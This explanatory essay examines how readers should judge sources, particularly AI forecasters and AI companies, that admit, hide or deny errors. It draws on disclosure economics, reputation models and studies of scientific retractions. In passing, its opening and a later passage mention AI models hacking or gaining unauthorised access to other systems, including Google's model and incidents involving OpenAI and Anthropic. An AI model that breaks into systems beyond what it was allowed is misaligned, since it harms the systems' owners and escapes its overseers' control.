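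Few admissions are entirely voluntary or entirely forced, so it helps to ask how likely the error was to come out anyway, and how soon. Matthew Barnett's early concession of his bet on AI milestones was almost entirely voluntary, while Google's confirmation that its model had hacked other systems was almost entirely forced. OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face is harder to classify, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and might eventually have traced it to OpenAI.

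If readers reward admissions, defensive sources have a reason to make more of them. Kellogg Insight's *Managing Managers’ Reputations* (2013) describes a model by accounting researchers Anne Beyer and Ronald Dye. In the model, forthcoming managers publish every earnings forecast they receive, while strategic managers publish only when it serves their interests. Investors who see a bad forecast become more confident that the manager is forthcoming, so strategic managers sometimes publish bad news too. In the running example, defensive sources might learn to volunteer 50% of their errors instead of 20%. An admitted error would then raise the chance that a source is careful to only 55%.

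Beyer and Dye first assumed that each manager was permanently either forthcoming or strategic. Their predictions were sometimes inconsistent, so they allowed managers to be forthcoming in some periods and strategic in others. They also expect managers with a strong reputation for openness to sometimes exploit it by delaying bad news. If AI commentators behave similarly, a frank admission from 2016 is weaker evidence of how open the same person is today, especially if she has since founded a company.

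### Character and accuracy

Readers often care more about whether a source's next claim will be right than about the source's character. Suppose careful sources are right 70% of the time and defensive ones 60%. A reader who thinks a source is equally likely to be either should expect a 65% chance that its next claim is right. If a voluntary admission makes her 75% confident that the source is careful, that chance rises to 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 60% = 67.5%. Even if she became certain that the source was careful, it would rise only to 70%.

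| What the reader has learned | Chance the source is careful | Chance its next claim is right | Chance its next claim is wrong and it doesn't volunteer this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 65% | 19% |
| One claim was right | 54% | 65.4% | 18% |
| One error, volunteered | 75% | 67.5% | 12.5% |
| One error, admitted after exposure | 46% | 64.6% | 20% |
| One error, met with silence | 16% | 61.6% | 28% |

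One admission can reveal much more about a source's character than about its accuracy, so it is most useful to people who expect to follow the source for years. After the voluntary admission, the chance that the source's next claim is wrong and the source doesn't admit it falls by a third. For someone who needs a single forecast today, expected accuracy rises by only 2.5 percentage points.

People tend to confuse accuracy with truthfulness. In a laboratory experiment on forecasters' reputations, Meloso found that evaluators overreacted to whether a message proved accurate. Their behaviour fitted a model in which people mistake accuracy for truthfulness. Someone who takes an honest admission as a sign of good forecasting makes the opposite mistake.

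In the table, the reader should also expect more accuracy after a volunteered error than after a correct claim. This odd result arises only because every candid source in the example is also fairly accurate. In reality, some candid sources are usually wrong. If one source in ten gets 80% of its major claims wrong and admits 80% of its errors, and the rest are evenly split between careful and defensive, the reader would start by expecting 60.5% accuracy. After a voluntary admission she should expect only 53%, because there is now a 31% chance that the source is one of these inaccurate ones.

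An admission of error can be a reason to trust a stranger's accuracy less. It is less worrying from someone with a good record, because you already have reason to think they are competent.

### When silence is bad news

Most sources say nothing about most of their past claims, and readers need some way to interpret this silence. Economists have studied the same problem with sellers who know more about a product than buyers do. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a monopolist who sells boxes of apples. Buyers can tell from the size of a box that it holds no more than 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller may say nothing, or something vague such as "at least three", but can't lie.

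If the seller says nothing, a rational buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have gained by saying so. By the same reasoning, the buyer takes "at least six" to mean exactly six. The seller therefore does best to give the true number. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches a similar result for a salesman who can withhold data but can't falsify it, and calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

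Economists call this process unravelling. Each seller who speaks makes silence a worse sign about the rest. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, illustrates it with students whose grade averages run evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. If only those above 3.8 reveal their grades, the silent students average 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 would do better to reveal theirs. Once they do, the silent average falls to 2.45, which gives more students a reason to reveal their grades, and this continues until only the worst students have nothing to gain by it.

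If a forecaster could publish a complete, scored list of her predictions with almost no effort, and everyone knew she had one, readers could fairly assume that an unpublished list was a bad one.

However, disclosure often harms the person who discloses. If revealing a grade did as much harm as losing 0.3 grade points, Smith's equations imply that students below 2.6 would stay silent, and readers should then guess that a silent student has a 2.3. If the harm equaled a full point or more, nobody would reveal anything. An AI company that expects lawsuits may lose a lot by disclosing, so its silence doesn't imply that it is hiding the worst possible news.

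Unravelling also fails if readers don't know whether there is anything to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, offered two theories of why managers withhold information even when releasing it wouldn't affect their firms' future earnings. In the one Smith presents, some managers have no information and can't prove it, so managers with bad news can hide among them. If half of the students had never received their grades, those who had received grades below about 2.83 would stay silent, but they would make up only 29% of the silent students. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* likewise concludes that unravelling stops when the audience is unsure what the speaker knows.

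Silence is also much more informative about whether a source is careful or defensive when the reader has checked the claim herself. Silence about a known error cut the chance that the source was careful to 16%. If the reader has no idea whether the claim was right, silence should lower that chance only from 50% to 45%. This is because a careful source stays silent in 76% of cases (70% because it was right and 6% because it hid an error), and a defensive source stays silent in 92%.

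Some sources have nothing to disclose because they never looked. Anthropic searched its records for unauthorised access only after OpenAI's disclosure, and found some. A company that has announced neither a search nor a breach may have safer models than Anthropic, or may not have searched.

In practice, people seem not to be suspicious enough of silence. In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015), 324 people played a game in which a sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or keep quiet, but couldn't lie. The sender earned more if the receiver guessed a high number, and the receiver earned more for guessing accurately. In theory, receivers should always take silence to mean a 1. Senders revealed about 95% of the 4s and 5s but hid most of the 2s. Hiding a 2 earned them more because receivers guessed too high when senders kept quiet.

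Many people who were too trusting as receivers were quite willing to hide low numbers when they were senders. Jin and colleagues found that play approached the theoretical result only when people learned the true number after each of 45 rounds. Telling them late in the session how often senders disclosed each number wasn't enough. Readers of AI commentary rarely find out what a source kept quiet about, and when they do, it may be years later, so they are unlikely to learn suspicion from experience.

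A source with something to disclose may stay silent for reasons other than guilt. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) adds the case of speakers who are unsure of their audience's preferences. A forecaster followed both by people who love AI and by people who fear it is in roughly this position, because any revision will annoy some of them.

### Why reputations distort changes of mind

Even someone who announces a change of mind may overstate or understate it. *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (Prendergast and Stole, 1996) models a manager who adjusts an investment as information arrives and wants to look like a fast learner. At first he changes course more than his information justifies, but later he becomes unwilling to change course when he should.

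Li (2005) explains in *Mind Changes and the Design of Reporting Protocols* that a new manager has no past decisions to defend, so a large change suggests that he has discovered something. After a few years, a large change suggests that his earlier decisions were wrong.

The model is about investments, but it plausibly applies to people who write about AI. If so, a dramatic conversion deserves less weight when the person took up the subject last year, while a grudging revision by someone who has defended the same view for 20 years may understate how far her private opinion has moved. Ajeya Cotra described feeling this pressure when she revised her timelines in 2022. Douglas Hofstadter's reversal is impressive partly because it goes against the pattern.

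The effect on your trust should also depend on who could see the evidence. *Escalation Errors and the Sunk Cost Effect* (1989) models managers who always abandon a course of action when public information contradicts it, but may persist to protect their reputations when only they have the information. By this reasoning, MIRI deserves extra credit for announcing that its main research programme had failed, because outsiders couldn't see most of the work and MIRI could probably have carried on for some time. A forecaster who gives up a prediction about a public benchmark deserves less extra credit, because the error would have been harder to hide.

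In Prendergast and Stole's model, admitting that an earlier choice was bad always hurts a person's reputation, but Li shows that it can help. She considers a consultant who gives an early report and then a final one based on better information. Suppose a talented consultant's information is right 70% of the time at first and 90% later, while a mediocre consultant's is right 50% of the time and then 60%. If both report honestly, the talented one will contradict himself in 34% of cases and the mediocre one in 50%, so a change of mind makes it more likely that the consultant is mediocre.

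But the mediocre consultant has less confidence in his new information, and he may repeat his first answer to look consistently right. If he hides four out of five changes of mind, he will contradict himself in public only 10% of the time. A public change of mind is then 3.4 times as likely to come from the talented consultant, which makes it a good sign.

This result depends on talented people's information improving faster than other people's. If mediocre people learn faster, perhaps because they start further behind, a change of mind needn't be a good sign. Li also finds that changes of mind count for more when the decision depends heavily on how accurate the reports are. Li's examples are wars and major economic reforms.

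### People with nothing to admit

People who make no checkable claims never have to admit an error. A careful source that makes 20 major claims will admit about five errors on average, while an equally careful source that makes two will probably admit none. Ranking sources by their admitted errors therefore mostly measures how many claims they have made, even before considering the errors that nobody noticed. Someone who says only that AI could be transformative but that much remains uncertain has given the reader no reason to move from 50%, and shouldn't get credit for a clean record.

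Richard Ngo relied on this kind of selection when he answered Ben Garfinkel's critique. He defended Eliezer Yudkowsky's mixed record as something to be expected from someone doing original work. In his view, original ideas look easy in hindsight, so readers underestimate how many foolish things they would have said themselves if they had tried to think about AI risk 20 years ago.

Ngo also distinguished a person's own estimate, based on the arguments as she sees them, from the estimate she reaches after taking into account that other intelligent people disagree. Someone who states only the adjusted estimate will usually look more reliable. But readers who then defer to her are deferring to someone who is already deferring to others, and the people who do the original thinking gradually lose influence.

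But a mixed record doesn't distinguish a pioneer from a crank, because cranks also make bold claims and are occasionally right. Originality explains why a person makes mistakes but not why she was so confident, since she could have said that her idea had a 20% chance of being correct. Readers also often need the probability itself. A government deciding what to do about AI needs to know whether the risk of catastrophe is nearer 5% or 99%, and an inventive thinker may be a poor guide to that.

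Scoring the claims can show whether boldness is a fair excuse for being wrong. In a hypothetical example, two writers both back the same ten bold claims, and most experts give each claim a 10% chance of being true. Four prove correct, so both writers are wrong about six. The table gives the total logarithmic score for each set of probabilities, where lower is better.

| Who | Probability given to each claim | Total score |
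|---|---|---|
| First writer | 50% | 6.9 |
| Experts | 10% | 9.8 |
| Second writer | 90% | 14.2 |

The first writer saw something the experts missed and did better than them, although most of her claims failed. The second writer backed the same claims and did worse than the experts. Both can fairly claim to have been early on four important ideas. Readers should listen to the second writer's ideas but heavily discount his probabilities. On this test, Ngo is right that original thinkers deserve attention despite their errors, and Garfinkel is right that this doesn't make their probabilities reliable. Many early writers on AI gave no probabilities, so readers can't score them this way.

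### When an error in one field matters in another

People who want to discredit an opponent often bring up a mistake the opponent made about something else. This is fair if whatever caused that mistake could also affect the new claim, and the critic should be able to name the cause.

In his forecast about radiologists, Geoffrey Hinton misjudged the job more than the software, so the error should lower a reader's trust in his forecasts about employment. It has little bearing on his claims about how neural networks learn, his own field. His warnings about AI risk are harder to classify because they depend partly on the technology and partly on how people and institutions respond to it.

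In the 2022 forecasting tournament, domain experts' optimism about technology helped their forecasts on AI but hurt them on climate. Short-run accuracy also did not correlate with beliefs about long-term risk. Skill on one question may therefore not carry over to another, even when the two seem related.

Candour may carry over between subjects more than accuracy does, since admitting a mistake takes much the same willingness in any subject. But a person's incentives can be very different from one subject to another, so a scientist who readily corrects her own papers may be far less open about the company that employs her.

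A reader who is unsure whether candour carries over to a new field can include that doubt in the calculation. If she thinks there is an even chance that it does, and that the admission is otherwise irrelevant there, she should put the chance that the source is careful in that field halfway between 75% and 50%, at 62.5%. The chance that its next claim there is right is then about 66%, compared with 65% for a source she knows nothing about.

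## How readers respond to admissions of error

Hardly anyone works out a likelihood ratio when a source admits a mistake. Psychologists have studied how people respond, usually by asking them to judge a fictional scientist who admits or denies an error. Other researchers have tracked how often real scientists' work is cited after a retraction. Nearly all of this research is about science, and there seem to be no published experiments on how people react when AI experts admit errors.

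### What scientists fear

Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015) recruited 281 published scientists, mostly psychologists, for *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*. Each read a story in which an independent laboratory repeats a study on a large scale, doesn't get the original result, adjusts the method and fails again. Half imagined that the original finding was their own, and half that it was someone else's. In some versions, the original scientist then posts, "it looks like I was wrong about the effect". In others, the scientist doubts the new study and still thinks the effect is real.

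Participants rated the damage to the scientist's reputation from 1 (least) to 5 (most). Those who imagined their own finding failing expected damage of 2.87, while those judging another scientist rated it 2.24. The gap is about one standard deviation, and whether participants were judging themselves or another scientist explained about 23% of the variation in ratings.

People judging another scientist gave a lower damage score to one who admitted being wrong (2.09) than to one who refused (2.38). The difference is about half a standard deviation, or 6% of the variation. Participants who imagined themselves in the story tended to expect that an admission would make others more suspicious of their other work, but the people judging another scientist were, if anything, slightly less suspicious of one who admitted the error.

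Fetterman and Sassenberg conclude that scientists overestimate the damage. They may be right, but one group predicted what "other scientists would" think while the other reported what "I would" think, and people may describe themselves as more forgiving than they are. Fetterman and Sassenberg acknowledge that participants may have said what they ought to think, and that many came from Twitter, where scientists may be keener on replication than scientists elsewhere. *The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology* (2022) says other research suggests that scientists' fears "may be well-founded".

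The experiment also had no version in which the scientist said nothing, so it can't show whether admitting the error improved the scientist's reputation or refusing to admit it did damage. The reasoning in the previous section suggests that the refusal accounts for most of the difference, because other people had already exposed the error.

### Self-criticism, silence and denial

*No harm in being self-corrective* (Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer, 2021) reports two studies with a total of 702 German-speaking members of the public. In one part of the second study, 288 people read an interview with a psychologist about his earlier research. Depending on the version, he said that he now had some doubts about the results and considered them preliminary, said that he had no doubts and considered them definite, or did not comment on either point. Readers rated him from 1 to 6.

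| Rating | Denied any doubt | Said nothing | Expressed doubt | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity and benevolence | 4.23 | 4.79 | 5.00 | 15% |
| Expertise | 4.56 | 5.10 | 5.14 | 10% |
| Credibility of his future research | 3.63 | 4.24 | 4.28 | 9% |

Denying doubt lowered every rating. Ratings for expressing doubt and saying nothing differed only slightly, and those differences could be due to chance.

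Readers are often right to penalise experts who deny their mistakes. *EXPERTISE, DISAGREEMENT, and TRUST IN VACCINE SCIENCE AND POLICY* argues that people can be justified in rejecting experts' claims when they have evidence that the experts refuse to acknowledge mistakes. But nobody had told these readers that the study was wrong, so they were penalising the psychologist for sounding certain, and would have done so even if his results were sound. They also had little reason to reward him for expressing doubts, because he didn't name an error.

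*Disclose your flaws!* (Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme, 2016) had earlier tested a more specific admission, in which a science blogger admitted to overgeneralising some results in a post. According to Altenmüller and colleagues, readers considered this blogger less expert than one who admitted nothing, but rated their integrity and benevolence higher. This is roughly how people should respond to a volunteered error.

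The first of the two 2021 studies, with 337 people, found a similar but small gain in perceived integrity and benevolence (3% of the variation) and no loss of perceived expertise. Altenmüller and colleagues suggest that their wording made the difference. Their psychologist said he doubted his old study "according to my current methodological knowledge", which implies that he has learned something since, whereas the blogger may have seemed merely careless. If this explanation is right, a few words can protect a source's reputation for competence without giving readers any more information about the error.

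### Rewarding the tone of an admission

The same study shows that a source can earn trust just by promising reforms. When the interviewer asked about reforms such as sharing data openly, the psychologist said either that his field didn't need them, that he would adopt some, or that he would adopt many. Readers rated the credibility of his future research at about 2.9 out of 6 if he called the reforms unnecessary, 4.2 if he promised some and 4.3 if he promised many. His answer explained 32% of the variation in credibility, while criticising his own earlier work made almost no difference.

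It makes sense to care more about what a source will do than about how sorry it sounds, but the psychologist had only made a promise. Readers gave him about as much credit for a small promise as for a large one, and they had no way to find out whether he kept it.

Sources can gain trust without admitting or promising anything. Koetke, Schumann and colleagues ran five studies with 2,034 people, and found in three of them that a scientist seemed more trustworthy when described as high rather than low in intellectual humility. A press officer or a friendly interviewer could describe a scientist this way. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Lessons learned* describes research in which scientists who shared their failures seemed warmer and more open, and recommends that scientists post about failed experiments. Doing so may help public support for science, but a scientist's warmth is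 weak evidence that their forecast is right.

A newcomer can make the same mistake with AI commentary. Suppose one forecaster writes, "This year has humbled me. I got so much wrong about AI, and I promise to do better." Another writes, "In March I gave a 40% chance that AI agents would replace our support staff by December. I counted the same survey twice, so I've cut it to 25%." The second deserves more credit because it identifies the old claim, explains the mistake and gives a new number, even though the first sounds more honest. That would be true even if the second were grumpy. It helps to rewrite an admission in one flat sentence, without the apology, before asking the six questions from the section on concessions. If nothing is left, the admission shouldn't affect your trust much.

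Readers outside these experiments may rely on tone even more than the experiments suggest. Of the 521 people who completed the first German study, Altenmüller and colleagues excluded 105 for failing questions about whether the psychologist had criticised his own work and whether he planned reforms. The results therefore describe only people who had taken in the basic content.

### Citations after a retraction

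Citations show how researchers treat real scientists, rather than what people say about imaginary ones in experiments. In *The Retraction Penalty*, Lu, Jin and colleagues (2013) studied 667 retracted papers and 45,039 unretracted earlier papers by the same authors. They matched each paper with others from the same field and year that had a similar citation history, then compared their citations after the retraction.

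The retracted papers lost more than 80% of their annual citations in the long run, whoever had reported the problem. When someone else had reported it, citations to each of the authors' earlier papers also fell, by 4.7% in the first two years and by 12.5% after five years or more. The earlier papers showed no significant loss when the authors had reported the problem themselves.

Lu and colleagues point out that this apparent reward for honesty could arise because scientists mostly report their more innocent errors. Other researchers would then be responding to the kind of error rather than to the admission. *The career effects of scandal* (Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger, 2017) found that citations to scientists' earlier work fell by 10% on average after a retraction, as if their colleagues had concluded that the work was mediocre. It also found that eminent scientists suffered more than less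 distinguished ones after fraud or misconduct, with no sign of a difference after honest mistakes. So the cause of a retraction seems to matter to other researchers.

Even with the lower penalty for self-reporting, a scientist who cares only about citations often has a reason to keep quiet. On the figures from Lu and colleagues, the retracted paper loses about 2.9 citations a year. If someone else exposes the problem, the author's earlier papers lose about 2.4 more between them, for a total of about 5.2. An author who confesses loses the 2.9 for certain but avoids the risk of losing 5.2, so staying silent loses fewer citations on average whenever the chance of exposure is below about 55%. A scientist who refuses to retract may lose even fewer. *Self-correction in science* (2022) says that a failed replication seems to reduce a paper's citations much less than a retraction does, if at all.

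Many readers never notice a retraction. *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* (2024) found that of 792 retracted articles with citations, 78% received at least one citation after retraction, and 30% received more citations after retraction than before. Articles retracted within a few months of publication have more time to collect citations afterwards, but these figures are still high for withdrawn research.

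### Errors that scientists keep to themselves

The Loss-of-Confidence Project tried to find out how many errors never become public. It began after the psychologist Dana Carney announced that she no longer believed in the "power pose" effects she had reported. Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues invited psychologists to publish statements about any of their findings in which they had lost confidence because of their own mistakes, and received 13 statements (*Putting the Self in Self-Correction*, 2021).

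Some of these statements contain information that no outsider could have found in the original paper. Christopher Chabris, for example, wrote that in a study of how chess masters recognise patterns, he and his co-author had tried different rules for discarding unusual data, then picked an uncommon one that gave results consistent with their hypothesis.

Rohrer and colleagues also surveyed 316 scientists anonymously. Of these, 44% had lost confidence in at least one of their published findings, and another 14% weren't sure. The researchers asked those who had lost confidence about the case for which they felt most responsible. Only 17% of these cases were on the public record. People who had kept quiet could give several reasons:

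- 68% didn't feel sure enough that the finding was wrong;
- 46% thought disclosure unnecessary because the finding had attracted little attention;
- 33% were concerned about hurting their co-authors' feelings;
- 24% worried about how other people would see it.

Fear for their reputation was not the main reason respondents gave, although people may be reluctant to admit to it even anonymously. The survey was not representative, because Rohrer and colleagues promoted it on Twitter and in online groups for psychologists and people interested in research methods, who may be unusually critical of their own work.

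A larger survey suggests that the problem extends beyond psychology. According to *Biomedical researchers' perspectives on the reproducibility of research* (2024), 874 respondents had tried to repeat one of their own published studies, and 373 of them (43%) had failed at least once. Only 36% had published their most recent attempt. That figure includes successful attempts, so it doesn't show that failures were less likely to be published.

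### Punishing the source that speaks up

When readers compare a researcher who has withdrawn a finding with one who hasn't, they may wrongly count one error against none. In the Loss-of-Confidence survey, about 7% of the whole sample had publicly disclosed a loss of confidence in a finding and about 37% had kept such a doubt private, assuming each respondent had only the one case they described. So among the roughly 93% who had said nothing in public, around two in five had a finding they no longer trusted. Others presumably had errors they hadn't noticed.

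The readers in the blogger experiment were right to think slightly less of the blogger's expertise. They would have been mistaken to then prefer a blogger who admitted no errors, on the assumption that that blogger was more accurate.

Scientists also learn from how their colleagues react. In *Opening the black box of article retractions* (2024), some researchers who had retracted papers because of data errors described encouraging colleagues and a sympathetic journal. Others were told by peers that they were sabotaging themselves, or swore never to request another retraction, and one researcher now teaches students never to admit errors.

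People can lose trust in a source even when it changes its advice for good reasons. *COVID-19 and Masking Disparities* (2023) describes how US mask guidance risked looking contradictory as researchers built on new evidence, and how people could use apparent backtracking as an argument against health agencies. Researchers writing in Scientific American found that many people assume a true expert "knows all", which may help explain the loss of trust. *From perception to action in public health emergencies* (2026) recommends that authorities say in advance what evidence would change their advice, then explain each change when it comes. This recommendation sounds sensible but is not a tested result. Readers can also ask whether the old advice was reasonable when the source gave it.

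### How far this applies to people who comment on AI

The US public sees scientists working on AI differently from scientists as a whole, according to a report quoted in Slashdot's *Survey Finds Public Perception of Scientists' Credibility Has Slipped* (2024), though the survey wasn't about admitting error.

The reluctance to admit mistakes probably applies to AI commentators too, because they also have reputations to protect and usually have no journal or co-author pressing them to correct the record. Readers may also penalize AI commentators for denying an error, but this could do more harm, because a reader who automatically marks down anyone who refuses to concede would sometimes punish the person who is right. In the failed-replication story, an independent laboratory had tested the finding twice. Disputes about AI are often much less clear. For example, Matthew Barnett and MIRI's researchers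 couldn't agree on what MIRI had originally claimed.

Readers of AI commentary are also more likely to take sides than the German volunteers, who presumably had no strong feelings about the psychologist's research on group processes. Someone who already fears AI may welcome a forecaster's admission that she underestimated its progress and be much less forgiving if she says she overestimated it. None of the experiments described here tested this, so it isn't safe to assume that an AI commentator who admits an error will be judged as leniently as the imaginary scientists were.

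The citation results probably apply least to admissions of error about AI. They depend on formal retraction notices and on specialists who can judge the rest of an author's work. Someone who quotes an old forecast about AI may never see the author's correction, and most readers can't tell whether the mistake affects the author's other claims.

The result about reforms is the most relevant to AI companies. A company that explains a failure nearly always promises new safeguards, and it is better to withhold most of the credit for that promise until there is evidence that the company has kept it, such as OpenAI's prompt report of its New South Wales breach.
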